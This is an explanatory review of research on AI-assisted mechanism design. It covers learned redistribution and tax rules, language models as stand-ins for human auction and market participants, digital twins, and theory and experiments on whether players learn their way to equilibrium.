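The learned rule therefore won with real people as well as in the simulation. Its narrowest win was against the rule it was trained against, and the result depended on how unequal the players were. It received 64.5% of the votes when everyone had ten coins, but only 47.4% when the poorer players had two or four, which is too close to half to show a preference.

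With equal endowments, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical, and a selfish player should contribute everything under either. The learned rule still did better, because people had to discover how each rule worked by playing. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that it gave contributors larger rewards than the standard rules so that people would learn to contribute sooner. An equilibrium analysis that assumed players already understood the rules would have missed this advantage.

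The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour on virtual players and earned £2 for each vote they won. They responded less to contributions than the learned rule did. They were more reluctant to give the richer player a low payout, and they rewarded poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had. But they had only an hour's practice, while the learned rule had ten million games, and the test used only groups in which the poorer players had four coins.

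### Did the designers need data on people?

Collecting thousands of games is expensive, and it would be unnecessary if training with self-interested simulated players produced equally good rules. To test this, Koster and colleagues repeated the training with "rational" players, who tried to maximise their own earnings. The resulting rule paid the poorer players generously and the richer one little. When people played under it, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and the group earned less in total than under the rule trained on imitators.

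When every player had ten coins, votes split almost evenly between the two rules. In the unequal games, about 60% of voters preferred the rule trained on imitators. The human data therefore seem to have helped mainly where the players' interests differed.

This is good evidence against one model of self-interest, but not a direct test of equilibrium. In the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) explain that each "rational" player started with a random level of generosity. After each round, she changed her contribution in whichever direction would have earned her more in that round, assuming nobody else would change theirs. An equilibrium player would correctly anticipate what the others would do, so the experiment doesn't show how a rule designed for equilibrium players would have fared.

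### Keeping a shared resource alive

In the investment game, players receive the same number of coins every round, however badly the last one went. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder problem in which a group can permanently exhaust its resources.

A pool starts with 200 units. In each round, a manager distributes units from the pool among four players, and each player decides how much to keep and returns the rest. The returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can never hold more than 200. If the manager hands out all 200 units and everyone keeps two sevenths of what they get, the players keep 57 units in total and return 143, which grow back to 200. They can repeat this forever. But each player can earn more in the short run by keeping more, and if the pool empties, it never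 recovers.

A manager who always gives everyone an equal share does nothing to discourage this. If the manager instead distributes units in proportion to what each player returned in the last round, a player who returns nothing once will receive nothing from then on.

The researchers trained imitators on 537 games, then trained a network to manage the pool so that the players would keep as much as possible in total over 40 rounds. Unlike the network in the earlier study, this one had a memory, so it could respond to the history of the game. They tested it on 160 new groups, 40 for each of four rules. The mixed rule is the average of the equal and proportional rules. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone has earned the same.

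| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Share of these with all four players still active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | all | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | all | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

Players kept about 150% more under the learned rule than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the others. The low inequality under the equal and mixed rules is not much of an advantage, because most of those groups exhausted the pool and nobody earned much.

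The imitators also predicted how people's results would vary from game to game, including the relation between a group's total earnings and its inequality. In longer simulations, games lasted 271 rounds on average under the learned rule, compared with 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal one. People played for only 40 rounds, so their games provide no evidence about the longer simulations.

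### A simpler rule that players preferred

By studying the network's decisions, Koster and colleagues found that it usually cut off players who returned too little for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller. They turned this last feature into a simple rule. When the pool holds R units, the manager divides a fraction w of them equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned last time, where

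w = (R/200)²².

The manager divides a full pool equally, but divides only 32% of a 190-unit pool and 10% of a 180-unit pool this way. Below 180 units, the rule is almost entirely proportional. The researchers chose the exponent 22 because it produced the highest earnings for the virtual players.

The virtual players were not trained on any games under this rule, but simulations with them correctly predicted that it would do about as well as the network. In a test with 40 groups per rule, both produced higher earnings than the proportional rule. Earnings under the two did not differ significantly, and the simple rule produced less inequality.

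The researchers then trained new imitators on all 990 games they had collected, and used these imitators to train a new network. In a test with 80 groups per rule, players earned more under the new network than under the simple rule, but their earnings were less equal. They still preferred the simple rule, rating it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again.

This preference may partly reflect what the researchers told players. They explained that under the simple rule, the manager's decisions would depend on the size of the pool and on what players returned. For the network, they said only that the manager wanted everyone to make as much money as possible. The experiment therefore can't distinguish whether players disliked the network's decisions or disliked not knowing how it made them. Since the rule with the highest earnings wasn't the one players wanted,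 a designer has to decide whether to maximise earnings or players' satisfaction with the rule.

A final experiment tested whether the network worked only on inexperienced players. Groups played three games in a row, each lasting at least 25 rounds. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the network and fell under the proportional rule, even though the instructions for the proportional rule now included how much players could keep without shrinking the pool.

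### Taxing simulated workers

Imitators can be unreliable under rules very different from those in the data. An alternative is to give simulated participants a goal and let them learn how to pursue it under whatever rules they face. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) designed income taxes this way in *The AI Economist*.

The workers live in a small simulated world where they gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Some earn more per house than others. A worker's reward rises with her after-tax income, though each extra coin adds less than the last, and falls with her effort. A planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally among the workers.

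The workers and the planner are both neural networks. The workers learn how to increase their own rewards under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes lead to the best results for society. Training is unstable because each side has to keep adapting to the other. If taxes are high before the workers have learned to earn much, they may learn not to work. Zheng and colleagues therefore gradually introduced first the cost of effort and then taxes, and exposed the workers to many random tax schedules before letting the planner optimise.

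The benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. The formula is known to be optimal in a simple economy where each worker makes a single decision, so it can be used to check the trained planner, which arrived at nearly the same taxes in that economy.

In the more complex world, the planner did better than Saez's formula. One goal was to maximize total income multiplied by an index of equality that runs from 0 to 1. A tax that raises equality from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers total income by 10% would increase this product by 8%. The planner's taxes scored 12% higher than Saez's on this measure with four workers and 8.6% higher with ten.

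This is partly because the formula treats each worker's response to tax as independent of everyone else's. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder made her buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of the poorer workers who gathered these materials, even though the tax didn't apply to them.

The workers also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years. Suppose the rate is 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% on all other income. Someone who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 118 coins in tax, but someone who earns 40 in one year and 260 in the other pays only 78. The planner's taxes still raised the most revenue.

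These workers are much more like the players in equilibrium theory than like Koster's imitators. Each aims to do as well as it can given the taxes and the other workers' behaviour, though training doesn't guarantee that they reach an equilibrium. Zheng and colleagues defend modelling workers this way by arguing that taxes involve high stakes and people face them repeatedly. But the Texas power companies also had high stakes and frequent practice, and most bid badly for at least a year.

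The evidence from people is limited. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the study, includes a test of a learned, two-humped tax schedule called "Camelback" with American workers recruited online. The schedule was competitive with Saez's taxes. That is encouraging for a schedule developed without human data, but it falls short of the clear lead in the simulations. The results in the 2022 article come from simulations alone.

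### Allowing for differences between people

A designer may get better results if she knows what kind of people she is designing for. For example, two workers may respond differently to the same tax because one is more skilled, but a planner can't observe skill directly. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that infers such hidden traits from behaviour.

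The method starts with records of complete episodes. One network estimates a participant's traits from everything she did, and a model uses these estimates to predict what will happen next under a given rule. The estimates improve as the model's predictions do, so the researchers don't have to label anyone's traits in advance. The designer, however, uses the method while an episode is still in progress, so another network learns to make similar estimates from only what has happened so far. The designer's rule can then respond to these estimates as they change.

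The designer can also train on episodes that the model generates, so it needs fewer real ones. In numerical experiments on setting taxes, coordinating a team and choosing a site for a facility, the method achieved better results than established alternatives and needed less data. Needing less data would be a large advantage with people, and the cost of recruiting them is also one reason some researchers are trying language models as participants. But a rule that responds to inferred traits gives people a new reason to act strategically. For example, a skilled worker might work slowly at first if she expected the planner to raise her taxes after learning how skilled she was.

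### From online games to public policy

Koster's experiments provide good evidence that a rule trained on networks that imitate people can work on new people. But the new people came from the same online platforms as those the networks imitated. They played the same game, in groups of four, for less than an hour and for small sums. A government that wanted to use such a rule would also have to know that citizens behave like the players, and none of the experiments tests this.

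People may also change their behaviour if they know that it will help train the rule, as Tacchetti and colleagues warn. In the investment game, for example, richer players could contribute very little during data collection unless the rule treated them generously. Imitators would copy this, and the designer might conclude that she had to pay richer players more. The participants in these experiments had little reason to try this because, unlike taxpayers, they wouldn't be subject to the resulting rule.

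Choosing rules by majority vote can also harm minorities. Koster and colleagues consider this less serious in the investment game, because the poorer players were always the majority, but they acknowledge that the method could favour a majority and harm a minority in other settings. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the goal the network maximises.

Learned rules may also be hard to explain. Koster and colleagues gave their first network no memory so that they could show its whole rule in a simple chart. Players rated it as more transparent and predictable than even the strict egalitarian rule, though nobody had described either rule to them. The network that managed the common pool responded to the whole history of a game, so the researchers could describe its general tendencies but could not give players an exact rule.

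A tax schedule with seven rates is easy to state, but people may still want to know why those rates were chosen. Zheng and colleagues say they can't give an intuitive explanation for the learned schedules, which rose and fell with income in ways that differed between simulated worlds. A government could hardly defend such rates by saying that they had worked well on simulated builders. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the rates in the original study were also above 50% at every income level and reached 80% for people on lower incomes, which voters would be unlikely to accept.

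The simple rule for the common pool suggests a more practical use for these methods. A designer can study what a network does, write a rule that people can understand, and test that rule on people instead of the network. In Koster's experiments, players earned somewhat less under the simple rule than under the best network, but the result was more equal and they preferred the rule.

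## Can language models stand in for human participants?

Koster's imitators needed thousands of recorded games and learned to play only one game. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt any game a designer can describe in words. For an auction, the designer can explain the rules, state what the painting is worth to the bidder and ask for a bid. Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions this way. The auctions with GPT-4o, their main model, cost less than $400 in total, whereas a comparable study with people costs roughly $15,000.

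The savings are useful only if the models resemble people in the respects that matter to the designer's choice.

### Three tests of likeness

Shah and colleagues tested five models without first training them on human bids. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models that answer without extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, works through a problem at length before answering, and Llama-3-8B is a smaller, less capable model. In each auction, three copies of one model bid against each other once, instructed to maximise expected profit.

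The seven settings were first-price and second-price auctions with independent private values, the same two auctions with common values, and three auctions with correlated private values (one with sealed second-price bids and two with a clock). The table shows how far bids were from the theoretical bids in four of these settings, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid.

| Bidders | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values | First-price, common values | Second-price, common values |
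|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | 60.0% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% | 54.1% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% | 59.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | 30.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% | 53.7% | 32.3% |

The researchers compared the models with people on the size and direction of their errors and on how the auctions ranked in difficulty for each group.

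The sizes mostly differ between models and people. No model fell within the human uncertainty range in more than two of the five private-value settings. The close matches in the first-price auction are weak evidence of similarity, because the human figure there depends heavily on an assumption about how people bid.

Language models also often err in the opposite direction from people. In second-price auctions with independent private values, about 92% of people's untruthful bids were above their values. When GPT-4o's bids differed from its value by more than 2%, they were too low 81% of the time, and Gemini's were always too low. Only Claude mostly bid too much, as people do. A seller who used GPT-4o to forecast revenue would therefore expect a second-price auction to earn less than theory predicts, but with human bidders it would probably earn more.

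The models match people better on which settings are harder. The five private-value settings form ten pairs, and in eight of them the same setting produced larger errors for both GPT-4o and people. This gives a rank correlation of (8 − 2)/10, or 0.60. The correlation was 0.67 for both Claude and Gemini on the four settings where they produced enough usable bids.

With so few settings, these correlations are weak evidence by themselves. A random ranking of five settings would produce a correlation of at least 0.60 about 12% of the time. All three models also matched people on the comparisons a designer is most likely to make, which is more persuasive. Like people, the models made larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and smaller errors with a clock than with sealed bids wherever there were enough bids to tell.

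### Playing well is different from resembling people

GPT-5-mini played the private-value auctions almost perfectly, which makes it a poor substitute for people. A seller who used it to simulate bidders would conclude that first-price and second-price auctions earn the same, and miss the extra revenue that Kagel and Levin's smaller first-price auctions raised.

Large errors don't make a model human-like either. Llama-3-8B often bid far from the theoretical predictions, but it did worse in the second-price auction than in the first-price one, whereas people do better in the second-price auction. The three most useful models made moderate errors that varied between auctions roughly as people's do.

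GPT-5-mini still made substantial errors in common-value auctions, where bidders must allow for the winner's curse. Like people and the other four models, it did worse in these auctions under first-price rules.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released more capable ones. If newer models play more like GPT-5-mini, they may be less useful for predicting human errors. But the evidence from other markets shows that newer models don't always play well.

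### Predicting the effect of a change

Shah and colleagues also used the models as a designer would, to predict whether changing an auction would help. They described the sealed-bid second-price auction as a clock showing a rising price, with each bidder dropping out at the price she submitted. This description reduced GPT-4o's average error from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but raised Gemini's from 5.0% to 9.3%.

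The researchers say Gemini had little room to improve because it was already bidding close to its values. That could explain why the new description didn't help, but not why errors nearly doubled. The human benchmark is also less clear than it seems, because people in that experiment improved only after watching the clock run, whereas the models just read a description of it.

In another test, GPT-4o bid in an online marketplace like eBay, where bidders can raise their maximum bids until the auction closes. With a fixed closing time, the decisive bid came in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. Under a rule that extended the auction after a late bid, this happened in only 2 of 30. People also bid late more often on eBay, which had a fixed closing time, than on Amazon's early auction site, which extended auctions after late bids.

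These tests support using models only as a cheap way to screen designs before testing the best ones on people. Shah and colleagues recommend first checking each model against known human results, and relying on a ranking of designs only when several models agree on it.

### A ranking the models got wrong

In matching experiments, language models can reverse the ordering of mechanisms found with human participants. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 (with reasoning turned off) and Gemini 2.5 Flash submit ranked lists in markets with five applicants and five places. They reused the instructions from an experiment with people that compared deferred acceptance with a variant, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance.

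The variant addresses a weakness of deferred acceptance. A school may provisionally hold one student, reject a second because of her, and later reject the first student too. Her application may then have hurt others without helping her. The variant cancels such applications and runs the procedure again. This can get students places they like better, but the variant isn't strategy-proof.

| Truthful rankings | People | Models |
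|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | about 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted variant | about 70% | 87% |

People were more truthful under the variant, whereas the models were more truthful under ordinary deferred acceptance, as theory would suggest. A designer who relied on the models to choose the rule under which people are more truthful would have chosen the wrong one.

### Smith's market with model traders

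Vernon Smith's 1962 double auction is a harder test for models, because traders must decide both when to make or accept an offer and at what price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated his first session with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest models in any of the experiments described here. The first two date from March 2026. They gave the traders the same limits as Smith's students and ran the market ten times with each model.

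The table shows the last of five rounds, where the competitive outcome would be six trades at $2.

| Traders | Trades | Typical distance of prices from $2 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's students | 6 | 7 cents | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 23 cents | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 31 cents | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 56 cents | 72% |

Only the markets with GPT-5.4 mini moved steadily towards the competitive outcome, and they stayed further from it than the markets with Smith's students did. The models usually improved on the best existing offer by one cent. GPT-5.4 rarely accepted an offer until the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers had almost closed, so many rounds ended before worthwhile trades could happen.

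The 22 traders shared up to 300 turns per round, and Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns might have produced more trades. Still, Gode and Sunder's random traders achieved nearly all possible gains in similar markets, whereas GPT-5.4 lost trades by holding out for a slightly better price.

### Different models favour different markets

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) compared five sets of trading rules with everything else the same. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a total gain of 120. The table shows the share of this gain that each model's traders achieved.

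| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92% | 98% | 64% | 100% |
| Sellers post prices | 68% | 75% | 55% | 68% |
| Buyers post prices | 68% | 86% | 51% | 60% |
| Continuous double auction | 80% | 89% | 81% | 35% |
| Bargaining in random pairs | 54% | 57% | 33% | 81% |

The call market, in which everyone submits a sealed offer and a central procedure matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, did best with three of the four models. But a designer choosing between the double auction and bargaining would reach opposite conclusions using Claude and Gemini, and the two mechanisms differed by more than 45 percentage points with each model.

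The rules also changed who gained from trade. Buyers received 84% of the realised gains on average when sellers posted prices, but only 14% when buyers posted them. The side that named the price generally made offers so attractive that it gave away most of the gains.

Chupilkin didn't test people in these markets, so the results show how much a simulation can depend on the model but not which model is closest to people. Small details of the rules may also matter. GPT-5 did well in this double auction, where each trader had one turn per round, while the newer GPT-5.4 did badly in Smith's market, where traders could keep moving their prices closer together in small steps.

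### Why do the models differ from people?

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews 15 comparisons of models and people in strategic games. Models tend to split money more equally than people do, guess closer to the equilibrium in the number-guessing game, and do worse when they have to coordinate. The review takes most of its results from abstracts, which rarely report how large the differences are. Many of the studies also used models that are now several years old, such as GPT-3.5.

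Teo suggests that models can retrieve the textbook solution to a familiar game from their training text, and so avoid the limits on reasoning that cause human errors. This explanation fits the guessing game well but the prisoner's dilemma badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate, and refusing is a dominant strategy, yet GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The explanation also can't easily account for the stalled trading in Smith's market, since that is one of the best-known experiments in economics.

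### Training a model on human choices

Researchers can train a general-purpose model further on records of human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur this way from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They described 160 psychology experiments in words and trained the model to predict more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

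They then tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data. It gave a typical choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for the original Llama. It also predicted people's choices better than Llama did in some experiments outside its training data, including economic games.

In most of these tests, Centaur predicted a person's next choice given that person's earlier ones. A designer considering new rules has no earlier choices under those rules to give the model. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices in three tasks. These resembled people's choices, but none of the tasks was an auction or a matching market.

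Critics have mostly objected to the claim that Centaur explains the human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. That may not matter to a designer who only wants good predictions, but without an explanation it is harder to judge where the predictions will fail. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), later models draw on a wider range of material, including social surveys and social media posts.

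### Digital twins

Another approach is to give a model detailed information about one person and have it answer as she would. Companies already sell such "digital twins" for market research. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins of Americans from their answers to over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and compared each twin's answers with the real person's.

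| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 means the twins' answers were off by about a quarter of the scale on average. The additional answers helped the twins capture differences between people but hardly made them more accurate.

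The twins' individual mistakes did not fully cancel out when averaged, which matters because mechanism designers usually need to predict a group. The researchers calculated that the twins' average answer was about as informative as the average of ten real people's answers. The twins' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Simulated bids that vary too little can mislead a seller even when their average is right. Suppose five people bid independently, each equally likely to bid any amount between $40 and $80. The highest bid is about $73 on average. If the simulated bids instead range from $50 to $70, the average bid is still $60, but the highest is only about $67 on average. A seller who relied on the simulation would underestimate the revenue from a first-price auction.

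The twins also showed more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they represented. Peng and colleagues tested them for the tendency to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed this tendency in a well-known published experiment but not in a new one, perhaps because the published result was in their training data. In any test on classic experiments, including Shah's auctions, a model could match the published result without being able to predict how people will behave under new rules.

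Newer or specialised models did not solve these problems. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, among others, but no version exceeded a correlation of about 0.23, and Centaur did worse than GPT. The twins were also more accurate for richer and better-educated people, which would be a serious drawback when designing a school admission system or a tax. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated survey respondents also exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and portray some opinions as nearly universal.

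### When AI agents are the participants

People are beginning to let AI agents negotiate, trade and shop for them. Anyone designing a market for these agents has to predict how the models will behave, whether or not they act like people. This is easier in one respect than predicting human behaviour, because the designer can test the actual participants cheaply and as often as she likes.

Language models tend to be closer to equilibrium than people when an agent can work out its best action from the rules alone, but the evidence does not show that they are always closer. In Hoshino and colleagues' experiment, the models almost always ranked their choices truthfully when participants received their best remaining choice in a random order, whereas only 40% to 60% of people were truthful in similar experiments. But Gemini ranked truthfully only about 70% to 90% of the time under top trading cycles,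 which is also strategy-proof.

Models can be further from equilibrium than people when success depends on timing or on coordinating with others. In Smith's market, the clearest example, the models' prices were further from the competitive price than his students' in every round. Struski and colleagues point out that this makes collusion harder to detect. Regulators might suspect AI sellers of colluding if their prices stay high and they undercut each other by only a cent at a time, but the models in this experiment also moved prices by a cent at a time without any sign of an agreement.

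Designers may therefore want to leave less of the coordination to the agents. Hoshino and colleagues compared matching mechanisms with free negotiation. They counted a result as stable if no two agents on opposite sides would both rather be matched with each other. Deferred acceptance produced stable results at least 86% of the time in every setting, compared with at most 60% when agents negotiated in randomly assigned pairs. Negotiation worked better when applicants could choose whom to approach, but it usually still did worse than deferred acceptance.

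Strategy-proof rules also protect participants from agents that are good at exploiting other rules. Under immediate acceptance, the models often misreported their preferences, and those that did generally got better places. They knew everyone's preferences, which made this easier than it would be in a real school system. Under the efficiency-adjusted variant, misreporting often backfired.

Rules that are easy for people may need adapting for AI agents. Clock auctions help people bid truthfully, but GPT-5-mini never completed one in Shah's experiment. It stated the right strategy at the start but did not then make a decision at each price. A designer could let such an agent submit the price at which it wants to drop out.

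Forecasts for AI agents may also depend on which models people use and what instructions they give. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found that the models behaved alike in competitive games but differed in how much they cooperated. Hoshino's models were about four percentage points less truthful on average when the instructions described a job market rather than school admissions.

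The auction, matching and trading experiments described here all put copies of a single model in each market, whereas real markets are likely to mix models from different companies with people. People may also play differently against AI agents. Teo cites an experiment in which people guessed lower in the number-guessing game when their opponents were language models, and Hoshino and colleagues cite one with 3,552 participants in which people were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew they were facing a language model. A designer therefore can't predict behavior in a mixed market simply by combining a forecast for people playing each other with a forecast for models playing each other.

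## What if participants learn as they play?

Most of the forecasts described so far concern people's first attempt at a game. But many mechanisms, such as the hourly electricity auctions in Texas, run repeatedly with the same participants. Their designers need to know where behaviour will settle, how long that will take and how much people will lose in the meantime.

Equilibrium theory alone doesn't answer these questions. *Individual evolutionary learning in repeated beauty contest games* (Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko, 2024) summarises three sessions of the number-guessing game in which groups of 13 to 15 people played ten rounds. Each group aimed at half of the median, average or highest guess. In equilibrium, everyone guesses 0 in all three games.

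| Target | Median guess in round 1 | Median guess in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the median | 19 | 0 |
| Half the average | 30 | 0.16 |
| Half the maximum | 40 | 20 |

With the third target, one person who guesses high is enough to keep the target high for everybody.

### Can learning always find an equilibrium?

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, show that no uncoupled way of learning leads players to Nash equilibrium in every game. Learning is uncoupled if each player adjusts her strategy without using the other players' payoffs, though she may use her own payoffs and everyone's current strategies. This restriction is natural because people can see what others do more easily than why they do it. The result limits economists' common defense of Nash equilibrium, which is that players will get there eventually.

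One example is a game in which Ann, Ben and Cat each say heads or tails. Ann wins $1 if she differs from Ben, Ben wins $1 if he differs from Cat, and Cat wins $1 if she differs from Ann. In the only equilibrium, each says heads half the time.

Now suppose Cat wins $1.10 instead of $1 when she says heads and Ann says tails. In the new equilibrium, Ann says heads 52.4% of the time, the only frequency that makes Cat indifferent between her two options. Ben and Cat still say heads half the time. If learning always leads to equilibrium, Ann must stay at 52.4% once everyone has reached the equilibrium. But her own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled learner who stays at 52.4% in the second game must also stay there in the first, where she should return to 50%.

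The same argument applies to Ben and Cat. When a player drifts away from 50%, nothing directly pulls them back, and Hart and Mas-Colell prove that some small disturbances must then grow. Their proof assumes that players adjust smoothly and without randomness, using only the current state of play, but it assumes nothing about how rational they are.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) obtain a similar result in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, even for players who know each other's payoffs. They consider any deterministic rule that sets the players' next strategies based on their current ones and never moves them away from an equilibrium. They say such a rule converges if some measure of distance keeps falling until the players reach equilibrium and is the same at all equilibria that are connected to each other.

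The counterexample has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. If play always flowed steadily towards the loop, the flow would shrink the whole set of possible strategies to a thin band around the loop without tearing it. That is impossible because the band has a hole and the whole set doesn't.

Such loops occur only when payoffs coincide in special ways. In the remaining games, one convergent rule is to choose an equilibrium and have everyone move straight towards it. But somebody has to find that equilibrium first, and no fast general method for doing so is known. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, conjecture that this is the real obstacle. They argue that if players could quickly compute every step of a rule that converges in all games, a fast method for finding equilibria would also have to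 exist. They show that two families of convergent rules are hard to compute under standard assumptions, but also give reasons why the general conjecture may be difficult to prove.

Accepting an approximate equilibrium doesn't always help. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version of Milionis and colleagues' work, presents games with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which no learning rule of the kind they study converges, even if players may forgo gains of up to about 0.09. These games don't depend on exact coincidences among the payoffs, but the result assumes that players keep their strategies unchanged at every approximate equilibrium.

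Players converge to equilibrium more easily when their learning rules involve chance. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if there is one. According to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), a simple rule leads players to such an equilibrium in nearly all games that have one, provided there are many players with few actions each. Neither result guarantees that players will reach equilibrium quickly.

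These theorems are less of a problem for a designer than for a theorist, because a designer only needs learning to work in the game she chooses.

### A tax rule with an adjustable penalty

Theodore Groves and John Ledyard proposed a mechanism in 1977 for paying for public goods, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid. Suppose five neighbours are deciding how many street lamps to buy at a cost of q each. Each neighbour sends a number, possibly negative, and they buy as many lamps as the numbers add up to. With N neighbours and X lamps, someone who sends m pays

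qX/N + (γ/2) × [(m − μ)²(N − 1)/N − σ²],

where μ is the average of the other neighbours' numbers and σ² is their variance. The first term is an equal share of the cost. The second penalises her for sending a number far from the others' average, and γ sets the size of this penalty. She can't influence σ², which is there to make the taxes add up to exactly the cost of the lamps, whether or not the neighbours are in equilibrium.

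In equilibrium, the value of one more lamp to each neighbour equals what it would add to her tax, which is

q/N + γ(m − μ)(N − 1)/N.

When we add this up over all the neighbours, the differences between m and μ cancel, so one more lamp is worth exactly q to the neighbours together. This is the condition for an efficient number of lamps, and it doesn't depend on γ. A designer who assumes players reach equilibrium therefore has no reason to prefer one penalty to another.

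Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, tested whether the size of the penalty matters in practice. Groups of five Caltech students played 25 paid rounds with a small penalty (γ = 1) and 25 with a large one (γ = 100), in either order. The efficient total was 5 in both cases. The five equilibrium messages were −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 with the small penalty, and all about 1 with the large one. With the large penalty, groups chose the efficient total more often and averaged 97.7% efficiency, compared with 91.1% with the small one.

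When the penalty is small, people who respond to the previous round overreact. Suppose γ is nearly zero and each of five neighbours wants five lamps in total, but their numbers add up to six. Each neighbour lowers her number by one, and the total drops to one. Each then raises her number by four, and the total jumps to 21. A larger penalty prevents such swings by discouraging people from moving far from the others' average.

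### Choosing rules that people can learn

A large enough penalty makes the game supermodular, which means each player wants to raise her number when the others raise theirs. If a supermodular game has only one equilibrium, players who keep responding to recent play will reach it from any starting point.

To see why, suppose everyone starts with the lowest allowed number. Their best responses can't be lower, so the next best responses are at least as high again, and the numbers climb until they reach an equilibrium. If everyone starts with the highest allowed number, the numbers fall until they reach an equilibrium. Any other starting point leads to numbers between these two sequences, and if there is only one equilibrium, both sequences end there.

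If each neighbour's value for X lamps is AX − BX², the mechanism is supermodular when γ is at least 2N times the largest B. In Chen and Plott's experiment this threshold is 18, and they used one penalty far below it and one far above.

Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, compared five public goods mechanisms, testing each on four groups of five Caltech students. The students played for 50 rounds and knew only their own preferences.

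| Mechanism | Equilibrium amount of the public good | What the groups did |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions | too little | settled near equilibrium |
| Equal cost shares | too much | did not settle |
| Groves–Ledyard, γ = 100 | efficient | settled near equilibrium |
| Walker | efficient | did not settle |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | efficient | often settled, but not on full honesty |

Mark Walker's mechanism looks the most attractive in theory because, in equilibrium, it is efficient and leaves everyone at least as well off as without the public good, which the Groves–Ledyard mechanism doesn't guarantee. But when players best respond to the last round, their errors grow. If all five players' messages are one too high, their next messages will be four too low on average. In 38 of the 50 rounds, the groups did not do significantly better than if they had bought nothing, and in four rounds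 they did significantly worse.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism was the most efficient of the five. Players report how much they value the public good, and truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. About 54% of reports were completely truthful, but there was no round, out of 200, in which all five players were truthful. The false reports reduced efficiency only a little because players described their preferences with two numbers, and many false pairs led to the same amount of the public good as the true pair. Most of the untruthful reports were close to one of these pairs. The high efficiency was also partly due to the preferences Healy chose. The mechanism usually collects more tax than the good costs, but with these preferences the waste was under 1% in equilibrium.

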